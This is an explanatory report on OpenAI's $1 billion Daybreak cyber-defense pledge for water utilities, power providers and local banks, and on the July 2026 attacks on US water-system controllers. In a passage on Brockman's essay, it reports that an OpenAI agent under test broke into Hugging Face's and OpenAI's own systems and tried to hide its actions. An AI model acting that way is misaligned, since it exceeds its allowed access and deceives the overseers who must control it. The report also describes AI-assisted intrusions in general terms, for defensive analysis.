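# Why OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak pledge puts water utilities, power providers and local banks first

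## What OpenAI pledged in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a program it valued at $1 billion. The program offers subsidized use of OpenAI's cybersecurity models to organizations that run essential services on small security budgets. Water utilities, electricity providers and local banks are among the first organizations OpenAI wants to help. Most of them buy their software from others and have few specialists to operate a new security tool, so they are not obvious first customers for advanced AI models.

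The commitment covers access to Daybreak, OpenAI's security service, along with training, technical support and partnerships, according to the company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI wants recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. The United States comes first, under the name Daybreak for America. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented the program to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

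OpenAI's list of priority groups begins with water and wastewater systems and electric grid operators. "Alongside" them it names state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after freely available software that other programs depend on) and any other organization with limited security resources. All of these groups can apply to the same fund. OpenAI reserves no share of the money for any of them and gives no rule for choosing between them.

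### Office computers and plant computers

A water utility's office PCs and servers handle email, bills and customer records, while its operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and chemical feeders. At an electricity provider, OT runs the breakers that switch lines on and off. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that switch equipment on and off according to a stored program, do much of this work. For example, at a water tank, a sensor sends the water level to a PLC, which starts the pump when the level falls below a low mark and stops it when the level rises above a high mark. An operator follows this on a screen and can change both marks. An intruder in the office network can steal records or lock up the billing system, but one who reaches the PLC can change the marks so that the tank overflows or runs dry.

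A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use, and a patch is a software change that removes it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a typical flaw in Google's Chrome browser. One component skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, and an attacker could use the resulting wrong number to read or overwrite memory used by other parts of the program. Google fixed the code.

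A PLC that still has its factory password, or that anyone can reach from the public internet, is open to attack even if its software has no errors. A patch can't fix these configuration flaws, so somebody has to change the password or close the connection.

Patching is also harder in a plant than in an office, where a PC can install an update overnight and restart. Plant equipment often runs around the clock and stays in service for decades, so a patch may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and the manufacturer may no longer issue patches for older devices. Axios noted on the day of the announcement that many operators also lack workers who understand how to protect physical systems, a shortage that software and training alone do not fix. A community bank has little operational technology (OT), and its risks lie mostly in office computers and in the account and payment software that an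 outside company, the core processor, runs for it.

### Daybreak and its two tiers

Daybreak combines OpenAI's models with Codex, its coding agent, and with products that partner companies build on them. The service's website, *Daybreak*, describes the work as a loop. The tools first list an organization's systems and search them for weaknesses. They then try to reproduce each suspected flaw, because many are false alarms. When they confirm a flaw, they identify who is responsible for the affected system, prepare a patch and check that it works. People review the consequential changes and verify the finished repair.

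OpenAI restricts access because the skill that finds a flaw for a defender also finds it for an attacker. Its ordinary models run behind safeguards that screen requests about hacking, and these safeguards stop some legitimate work too. Many defenders had run into high refusal rates across the leading AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August. That month OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers:

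- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the mainline models, at that time GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level screening. It is for common defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malicious software, investigating incidents and testing patches.
- Daybreak Red gives approved teams specialized cyber models, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber. These help with more sensitive work, such as building a working exploit (a program that actually uses a vulnerability) to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

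The tiers differ widely in how they handle offensive techniques. In OpenAI's internal test of requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, because the model itself still refuses most such tasks when the outer screening is removed. The test measures willingness more than usefulness, and the specialized model did worse than the mainline one on another OpenAI evaluation, which scored the discovery and write-up of vulnerabilities. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, and it is very likely the tier that matters for small operators, since they have no reason to write exploits.

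Users of either tier must verify their identity and provide legal attestations, and OpenAI monitors their use. Since 1 September 2026, individual account holders have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems. A utility that follows this advice would let the models examine copies of its code and settings without giving them access to its live controls.

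OpenAI said thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak when it made the pledge. It gave cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement as examples, but did not say how many of the 2,000 were utilities or banks.

*OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two tools that OpenAI had added to the service by November. Daybreak Red Team, which is separate from the Red tier despite its name, tests web applications for attack paths and checks whether a patch blocks them. Defense Factory takes findings from existing security tools, traces them through the code and drafts patches for engineers to review. Both tools work on source code, the human-readable text of a program. To run Defense Factory's cloud scans, a team must connect a repository on GitHub, a site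 where programmers store code. Organizations that only buy finished software rarely have one.

### What the billion consists of

The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, not cash, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* describes credits for AI tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and in which its usage is measured. A utility cannot spend these credits on a technician's salary or a replacement for an aging PLC.

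OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear what the $1 billion covers. In one passage of the announcement, it covers access, training, technical support and partnerships. In another passage, and on the Daybreak website, the full amount is for subsidized access. The split could matter a good deal to an operator without security staff, which may benefit more from a person who explains the findings than from additional tokens.

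The size of the subsidy is equally hard to judge, because OpenAI gave no list price for Daybreak. Without one, outsiders cannot work out how much scanning or patching $1 billion buys, or what it will cost OpenAI. That cost depends on the computing and staff time behind the service and could be well below the face value of the credits. "Subsidized" also need not mean free. OpenAI used the term "no-cost" for the credits of up to $1 million it offered after the summer's attacks on American water systems, but not for the $1 billion.

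Organizations apply through OpenAI's online form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, where they describe what they protect and how credits would help. According to a notice on the form, submitting it does not guarantee eligibility, funding, access to a model or any particular timeline.

The six-month target is ambitious for the intended recipients. To use up $1 billion by March 2027, they would have to consume about $167 million in credits and support every month. Divided equally among 10,000 organizations, the total would be $100,000 each over six months, which is a lot of AI use for a utility with a handful of employees. Larger recipients, such as state governments and regional banks, could use far more. OpenAI does not say what will happen to any portion left unused by then.

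### How the program grew

In February 2026, seven months before the $1 billion pledge, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* introduced a pilot that gave vetted users stronger cyber capabilities. It also promised $10 million in API credits, which are prepaid use of the models through a programming interface. Accounts of the program often date this money to April, when OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organizations. Also in April, Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, reported that the credits would be distributed through a Cybersecurity Grant Program. The participants were open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers and large enterprises.

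Daybreak followed in May, built on the same system of vetted access. *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026) describes it as an initiative to help developers write more secure software from the start. In June OpenAI added a program for security vendors. It also added Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to repair widely used open-source software. More than 30 projects had signed up by then, including the programming languages Python and Go, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

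Up to this point, the program served software developers and security researchers. The $1 million offer was instead for affected states and water utilities. Help Net Security points out that the September pledge is a thousand times larger than that offer. It is also a hundred times larger than the February credits. OpenAI does not break down the $1 billion, so it is unclear how much of the increase will go to utilities and how much to the program's original users.

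### Half price for governments

On 10 September, a week after the pledge, OpenAI and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US federal government, announced a separate agreement. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), "every verified government entity" will get approval for Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price. Daybreak Red remains available on request at full price. The agreement runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, and OpenAI extends the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. The company also waives the usual $15 per user monthly license fee for its general AI tools and halves the charges for using them.

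This discount is in some ways firmer than the $1 billion pledge. It is fixed at 50%, its end date is more than two years away, and verified government bodies do not have to compete for it. But a city would still have to pay $10,000 for Daybreak Blue work that otherwise costs $20,000. OpenAI says the agreement "builds upon" the September pledge but does not say whether such discounts count toward the $1 billion.

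It is unclear whether a city-owned utility qualifies, because OpenAI does not define "government entity". A water department inside a city administration seems to fit the plain meaning of the term, and OpenAI says it wants to support government defenders who protect utilities, among other systems. A separately incorporated water district or municipal power board may also qualify, but would need to ask. Investor-owned utilities, customer-owned electric cooperatives and private banks are not government bodies, so the relevant offer for them is the credits of 3 September.

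### Access outside the United States

OpenAI said on 3 September that it intended to extend the model to partner countries "in the coming weeks". On 23 September it announced that it would offer Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure, working with the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Ukraine's national incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, the energy sector and telecommunications.

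In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* put NATO's use of the company's models at up to 300 billion tokens a month. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, adds that national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access. Zorz reports that the European Union's cyber agency ENISA and the EU institutions' own response team used models from several companies to review 27 software projects, and that the projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. Zorz also reports that the Polish response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, and that MikroTik has released fixes.

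These users are national and international bodies with their own specialists. Polish researchers, for instance, directed the MikroTik work and checked the findings on real systems. Zorz does not mention the $1 billion, and it is unclear whether any of this foreign use draws on it.

### Uptake so far

By early December 2026, halfway through the six months, there was no known public figure for credits awarded or operators enrolled under the pledge. At the start of November, OpenAI was still inviting defenders to "register their interest".

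The published figures do not show how many organizations the pledge will help. The 2,000 approved organizations had joined Daybreak before the pledge. OpenAI also reported that representatives of utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia attended a meeting in the week of the announcement, and that those utilities together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security notes that this figure counts utilities that came to a meeting. OpenAI is also running a pilot for public-sector and water-system defenders with the MS-ISAC, an information-sharing center for state and local bodies, but has not disclosed how many will take part.

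OpenAI publishes results on the Daybreak website only for open-source software, not for water utilities, power providers or banks. It counts 65 projects under review, 1,885 issues, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted, or about one accepted patch for every four issues. It also reports $17 million in credits and direct support for the open-source work.

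## OpenAI's stated reasons and other explanations for its choice

OpenAI's main argument for the pledge is that defenders need to repair their systems before attackers have AI as capable as OpenAI's own restricted models, which it expects to happen before long. It calls the time until then the "defender's window." Urgency alone doesn't explain why a water utility should come before a software company, so OpenAI also argues that small operators protect vital systems with very little money and staff.

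Other explanations are less flattering. OpenAI made the pledge on the day it released its most capable model, while its safety record was under scrutiny and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Three months earlier, the president had ordered federal agencies to help much the same operators. The program could also bring OpenAI thousands of long-term customers.

### The defender's window argument

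OpenAI's argument is spread over an essay by Greg Brockman, an open letter and the announcement of 3 September. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AI makes old weaknesses in computer systems cheap to find and exploit.
2. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside their maker's control, are only months behind the best restricted models.
3. Until they catch up, approved defenders have better tools than most attackers and can use them to fix the same weaknesses.
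4. Large firms can already pay for such tools and for people to run them, but small operators cannot.
5. Subsidized help should therefore go first to small operators of essential services.

Brockman wrote *The Defender's Window* in response to a security failure at OpenAI. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide its actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Brockman saw the incident as a preview of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. He believes every company has serious flaws hidden in its older systems, from coding errors to permissions nobody remembered to remove.

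The essay also gives a small example of using AI for defense, in which Brockman asked ChatGPT to check a simple personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, mostly by changing settings. Many were probably harmless on their own. Brockman writes that AI "may shift" the economics of security toward defenders, because it can also write safer code and help prove mathematically that a program is secure.

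The open letter followed on 27 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published by OpenAI, warns of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and says security teams in critical infrastructure have historically lacked resources. It asks governments to fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. It asks leading AI companies to provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, especially to operators of such services. A week later, OpenAI offered most of this, but with credits instead of funding.

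OpenAI explained its choice of recipients in the announcement, writing that it was "starting where the gap is greatest", with defenders who carry great responsibility without the resources of the largest companies. Later that month Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, repeated the argument about time at an event in New York. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) quotes her as saying that the company was "really rushing" to get its tools to infrastructure operators and governments before criminals had similar ones.

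The number of signatures on the letter is weak evidence that the argument is right, because many signatories sell AI or security products and gain when other organizations spend more on defense. Governments have less of a commercial stake, and some have reached a similar view. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful offensive tools away from malicious users, and shares that view.

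### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented case involving a water utility comes from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organizations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files and asked Dragos, which specializes in protecting industrial systems, to examine the utility's part of the case.

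Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analyzed the data the intruder collected. The intruder showed no particular knowledge of industrial equipment and had not set out to attack any. But within hours, Claude identified one server in the office network as a route toward the utility's OT. The attempts to get through it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had breached the OT.

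The case supports the claim that AI makes attacks easier. According to Dragos, AI cut the work on attack tools from days or weeks to hours and gave the intruder expertise they lacked. But the techniques were familiar, and Dragos cautions against hype. It has not seen AI give anyone new capabilities against industrial systems or disrupt infrastructure on its own.

The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned on 19 August that unknown actors were using AI-generated scripts to scout PLCs made by Siemens and prepare attacks on them. The targets were in US sectors including water treatment, energy, chemicals and food production. A successful attack could damage equipment, stop industrial processes or cause safety incidents. The NSA and its partner agencies recommended mostly basic measures, such as installing patches, taking the controllers off the internet and restricting who can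 log in.

The activity described in this warning consisted mainly of reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Two weeks later, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported laboratory tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs of the kind that water utilities use.

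Slow patching adds to the danger because a published fix reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed the fix is still exposed. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn newly published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox can update itself on millions of computers within days, but a utility's controllers would be exposed for much longer if AI proves as good at exploiting industrial software as browsers.

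This evidence supports OpenAI's claim about old weaknesses and applies fairly well to water and power operators. None of it involves a small bank, and the NSA's list of targeted sectors does not include finance.

### How long the window is

Brockman wrote that open-weight models were "only a few months behind" the best models in cyber capability. Epoch AI found a similar gap. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index of cyber ability, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in general ability at four months.

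The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run its own tests a few months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the simulated networks, so the results compare the models with each other but don't show how they would do against an alert security team.

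AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". That finding is consistent with a gap of a few months, because the leading closed models had improved sharply in the spring. AISI warned that it could not tell from its result whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly.

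OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, an open-weight model will match it in March or April 2027. The early March target for using up the credits fits the argument well, whether or not OpenAI chose it for that reason.

One problem with the idea of a window is that attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models. The Monterrey intruder used closed commercial models, including OpenAI's, despite their safeguards. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, acknowledges that criminals can do real harm with mid-range systems. Many small operators are probably already exposed to such attackers. That is a good reason to help them, but it has little to do with how far open-weight models lag behind the most advanced models.

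Repairs may also take too long. Six or seven months is a long time for a software company, but it may not be enough for a plant that has to wait for a planned shutdown. But if AI companies keep restricting their newest models, each release will give approved defenders a new lead of several months. OpenAI's warning that the window "will not stay open indefinitely" is true for any one generation of models, but it is less clear that defenders will lose their advantage overall.

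### Where the gap is greatest

The least controversial part of the argument is that small operators cannot protect themselves the way large firms do. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that large organizations can pay skilled teams to watch their networks around the clock, while small ones cannot afford large teams or the most talented people. Critical infrastructure is especially hard to defend because the systems are complex, varied and numerous.

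Lohn is more doubtful about the general effect of AI. After reviewing nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer overall. AI favoring defenders, as Brockman hopes, is therefore one of several possible outcomes, and it is less likely for an organization with nobody to operate the tools.

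Large firms are vulnerable too. The agent that reached Hugging Face had first breached OpenAI's own research systems, and both companies employ far more specialists than a rural utility. OpenAI's argument requires only that large firms can buy help without a subsidy, not that they are safe.

It is less clear that need is a reason to put these operators first. In the April plan, OpenAI gave priority to companies whose work protects "thousands or millions of downstream users", such as security vendors and cloud providers. A patch from the manufacturer of a common controller can protect every utility that installs it, while a subsidy to one utility protects only that utility's customers. By OpenAI's own account, the operators with the greatest need are also among the least able to use its products. It wrote in the same plan that many small hospitals, water utilities and municipalities lacked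 the capacity to run advanced cyber models directly, and that it would reach them through intermediaries.

The argument also does not show that they need OpenAI specifically. Brockman recommends OpenAI's tools but adds that there are "plenty of competitors" and that the choice of tool matters less than getting capable AI to defenders quickly. The open letter advises organizations to use cheaper models for most work and save the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task, compared with $15 for a closed model of similar ability. A small operator with ordinary weaknesses might benefit more from a cheap model and a person to act on its findings than from generous access to an advanced one.

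### Scrutiny, Astra and the share listing

The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a strong motive to support cybersecurity publicly. Brockman admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. In August, OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. A billion-dollar program for defenders would help OpenAI draw attention away from the incident or, on a more charitable reading, make amends for it.

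The release of GPT-6 Astra is an even closer match in time, since it came on 3 September, the same day as the pledge. On 7 August, while the model was still in development, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. At this level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

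OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before the release and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, which the company planned to offer first to a group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue. Daybreak thus lets OpenAI put its most sensitive capabilities to legitimate use, and the pledge gives it more verified defenders to serve.

The shared date does not establish OpenAI's motive. The company would announce a defensive program on the same day as a risky release if it wanted to distract from the release. It would also do so if it believed its own argument, because defenders have limited time after each new model is released before attackers catch up.

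OpenAI's planned share listing may also have been a factor. In September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that this gave both companies a reason to show investors that powerful models come with visible protections. A pledge of a large, round sum like $1 billion would serve that purpose well.

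These pressures explain why OpenAI might make a large pledge in early September, but not why it chose these recipients. A billion dollars for hospitals, schools or open-source software would have answered critics and reassured investors about as well. If anything, Astra's rating is a reason to choose other recipients. The model's new ability is getting into well-protected systems, while a utility with a factory password on its controller was already at risk from much weaker tools.

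### The executive order

The order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 comes much closer to explaining the choice of sectors. Section 2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Their aims include making security tools more accessible to state and local authorities and to "operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, the tools may include "covered frontier models", the order's term for AI models whose cyber abilities exceed a classified threshold.

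The order is addressed to federal agencies, places no duty on OpenAI and provides no new money. It rules out a mandatory license but describes a voluntary framework for releasing powerful models. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. They can also work with officials to choose which partners get it early, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

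The strongest version of the political explanation is that OpenAI wanted the government's goodwill just as it prepared to release a model with Critical cyber capabilities. Officials had already shown that they could affect such releases. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had staggered the release of its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns and issues the administration had raised. The administration had also named Mythos as an example of the AI behind Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse it set up under the June order. OpenAI could show that it was at least as useful as Anthropic by paying for access that the order asked agencies to arrange.

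Michael Coe, a vice president of the American Public Power Association, told S&P Global that administration officials had also urged utility executives and AI developers to discuss what the new models meant for the energy sector. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met American power companies in July to talk about protecting the grid, according to Johnson, who cites Politico.

Helping these operators is also popular in both parties. Naz Durakoğlu, a senior Senate staff member, said at the New York event that there was agreement "pretty much across the board" on getting defensive AI to critical infrastructure operators, although the parties still differ on regulation. Voters quickly notice when the water or power stops, but few have heard of the software libraries that OpenAI was already helping to repair.

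Technology companies could also have influenced the order. ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026) reports that the president had planned to sign an AI order in May but delayed it after technology executives reportedly objected to some provisions. It does not say which companies they came from or whether the passage on banks and utilities changed. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, so that passage was probably not a late addition.

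### The commercial value of the program

Small operators could still be valuable customers because there are many of them and utilities tend to keep systems for a long time. A utility that trains its staff on Daybreak and builds it into its routine would have to repeat that work if it switched suppliers. OpenAI's credits let a utility start using Daybreak at little cost, but when they run out, it must pay, find another subsidy or give up the tool. The Next Web similarly writes that the program both lowers the cost of defense and installs OpenAI's models "inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking."

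The form of the pledge supports this reading. Credits may cost OpenAI less than cash would, and the six-month target encourages quick adoption. A city utility that qualifies for the half-price government agreement could then switch from credits to paying the discounted rate. Competition is also a factor, since The Next Web describes Daybreak as OpenAI's answer to Mythos and Anthropic could pursue the same operators.

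OpenAI's position against Anthropic may also have shaped its choice of recipients. The April plan criticizes limiting cyber models to "a very small number of approved partners" and favors wide access. Small utilities and local banks are the clearest examples of defenders that a narrow program would leave out, so supporting them strengthens OpenAI's case for wide access regardless of how much they eventually pay.

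The commercial motive explains why the help takes the form of OpenAI credits better than it explains who receives them. If OpenAI mainly wanted revenue, large utilities and national banks would be better targets, because they have budgets and staff who can use the tools. The list does include grid operators and regional banks, some of which are sizable businesses, but the emphasis on organizations with few security resources makes little sense if OpenAI was looking for the best customers.

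### Which operators the documents name

OpenAI's April plan came before both the order and the July attacks on American water systems, so neither can have inspired it. The table compares the operators each document names.

| Document | Water | Electricity | Banks | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's action plan, April 2026 | Small water utilities | Not named | The financial sector as a whole | Small hospitals |
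| Executive order, June 2026 | "Local utilities" | "Local utilities" | Community banks | Rural hospitals |
| Open letter, August 2026 | Water utilities | Not named | Not named | Hospitals |
| OpenAI's priority list, September 2026 | Water and wastewater systems | Electric grid operators | Community and regional banks | Not named |

Water appears throughout, and OpenAI was concerned about small water utilities before the order. This supports its stated reason but does not rule out a political motive. For the April plan, OpenAI drew on conversations with federal and state officials, who may have brought up the same operators.

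The order better explains the choice of local banks. In April, OpenAI wanted to start with the financial sector because it is a prime target and matters to global stability, but those reasons apply most strongly to large banks. The June order and OpenAI's September list both include community banks, but the open letter published between them does not. The argument about need could justify including them, but it would equally justify including many other small organizations. Power providers fit the argument about need, but the order also covers them as local utilities, and OpenAI had been in direct contact with them since at least July.

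Neither the argument about need nor the order can explain why hospitals are missing from the list of priorities in the September announcement. OpenAI named hospitals in April, as did the order in June and the open letter in August. The announcement mentions health systems near its end, and a hospital can apply as an organization with limited security resources. OpenAI has given no reason for leaving hospitals off the list.

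## The July 2026 attacks on American water systems

In late July 2026, less than six weeks before the $1 billion pledge, intruders tampered with PLCs at water systems across the United States. They connected to devices that anyone could reach over the internet, changed a few settings and locked the operators out. The attacks made OpenAI's earlier concern about small water utilities look well founded, but they don't fit neatly with a program built around finding and repairing software flaws.

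### From the federal warning to Minnesota

On Wednesday 22 July, seven federal bodies updated an April warning about hackers linked to Iran. The FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attacks on PLCs in local government, water and energy since at least March. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses. The hackers worked from rented servers and connected to the PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software. At one site, they loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

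The agencies told operators to take their PLCs off the public internet and listed the Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens models they had seen the hackers target. The list did not include the two Rockwell models involved in the attacks that followed, so a utility that checked only for listed models could have missed the danger. But the agencies also warned that any internet-exposed PLC might be at risk, and disconnecting would have worked for every model. Utilities had only four days to act on the update, although the original warning was more than three months old.

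On Sunday 26 and Monday 27 July, intruders attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, a water operator arrived on Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to save water. The crews isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that nobody lost water, because the city's tower usually holds enough for two days.

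In Plymouth, the intruders knocked several devices offline, including PLCs that track water levels, pressure and pumps over a cellular network, but the water supply continued. Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency before deciding that the immediate threat had passed.

### The spread to at least 12 states

Wisconsin officials detected malicious activity at water facilities on the same Monday, according to CNN. Michigan received a federal alert on Tuesday and later counted nine affected systems, all of which kept operating safely, according to Fortune (2026). By Thursday 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) put the number of states at 12 or more on 4 August, citing ABC News. Federal officials did not publish a list of the states, but press reports also named South Dakota,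 New Jersey, Georgia, Alabama and Arkansas.

In guidance dated 21 August, CISA gave its first national figure, saying it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes CISA as saying the activity was "commonly via programmable logic controllers (PLCs) connected directly to a cellular modem". eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) points out that the figure counts targets. It may include failed attempts and more than one system at the same utility.

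CSIS, a research institute in Washington, made its own tally from public reports. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. The total of 51 is about half of CISA's figure, but CISA could also count activity that no utility had made public. Either number is very small compared with the country's roughly 151,000 water systems. The campaign was unusual because so many utilities had equipment trouble at once. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin he could not recall another case with as many.

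### How the intruders locked operators out

A water system's wells, tanks and pumping stations can be miles apart. A cellular modem lets a PLC at a remote site communicate with the control room over a mobile phone network. In a safe arrangement, a gateway checks who remote users are before letting them reach the PLC. According to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026), many of the PLCs in the July attacks had no gateway or firewall in front of them. Anyone who found one with an internet scan could try to log in, and some still had their factory passwords or no password.

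Once connected, the intruders usually changed the PLC's IP address and set a new password, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water. An IP address is the number that other computers use to find a device on a network, so the control room's software kept looking for the PLC at its old address and lost contact. The new password kept operators from logging in to change the address back.

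The consequences depended on what the PLC did. If it only monitored equipment, staff lost their readings and had to check the site in person. If it controlled a pump or valve, they could also lose the use of it. Utilities whose workers could run the equipment by hand were better able to keep the water flowing. CISA (2026) reported on 30 July that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

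At least one organization also found unexplained differences in the PLC programs at several of its sites. This is potentially more dangerous than a lockout, which operators notice quickly. An altered program can switch off alarms or let equipment run outside its safe limits while the control room screens look normal. The FBI and EPA therefore told utilities to check their PLC programs and to make sure a backup was clean before restoring it.

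### The night in Clayton County

The Clayton County Water Authority, south of Atlanta, supplies more than 250,000 people. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* gives the most detailed account of its outage. A pumping station failed at about 1 a.m. on Monday 27 July, and some customers had low pressure or no water. Crews restored pressure by around 4 a.m.

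The authority also told customers to boil their water as a precaution. Pressure normally pushes water out through small leaks in a pipe, but when it drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. The authority lifted the notice on 28 July, after tests showed that the water was safe. Customers had weak or no supply for about three hours, then had to boil their tap water for a longer period.

The public did not hear of a possible attack for a week. On 3 August the authority announced that "unauthorized cyber activity" might have caused or contributed to the failure. It said it had been working with the FBI and CISA and had no evidence that anyone had taken billing or payment information. Soon after, a spokeswoman said the authority could not confirm that the intruders had used PLCs, because it was still waiting for a report on the cause, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water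 systems were hacked. Were mini computers the way in?* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that by 20 August the authority was describing the event as an attack that had briefly disrupted its OT.

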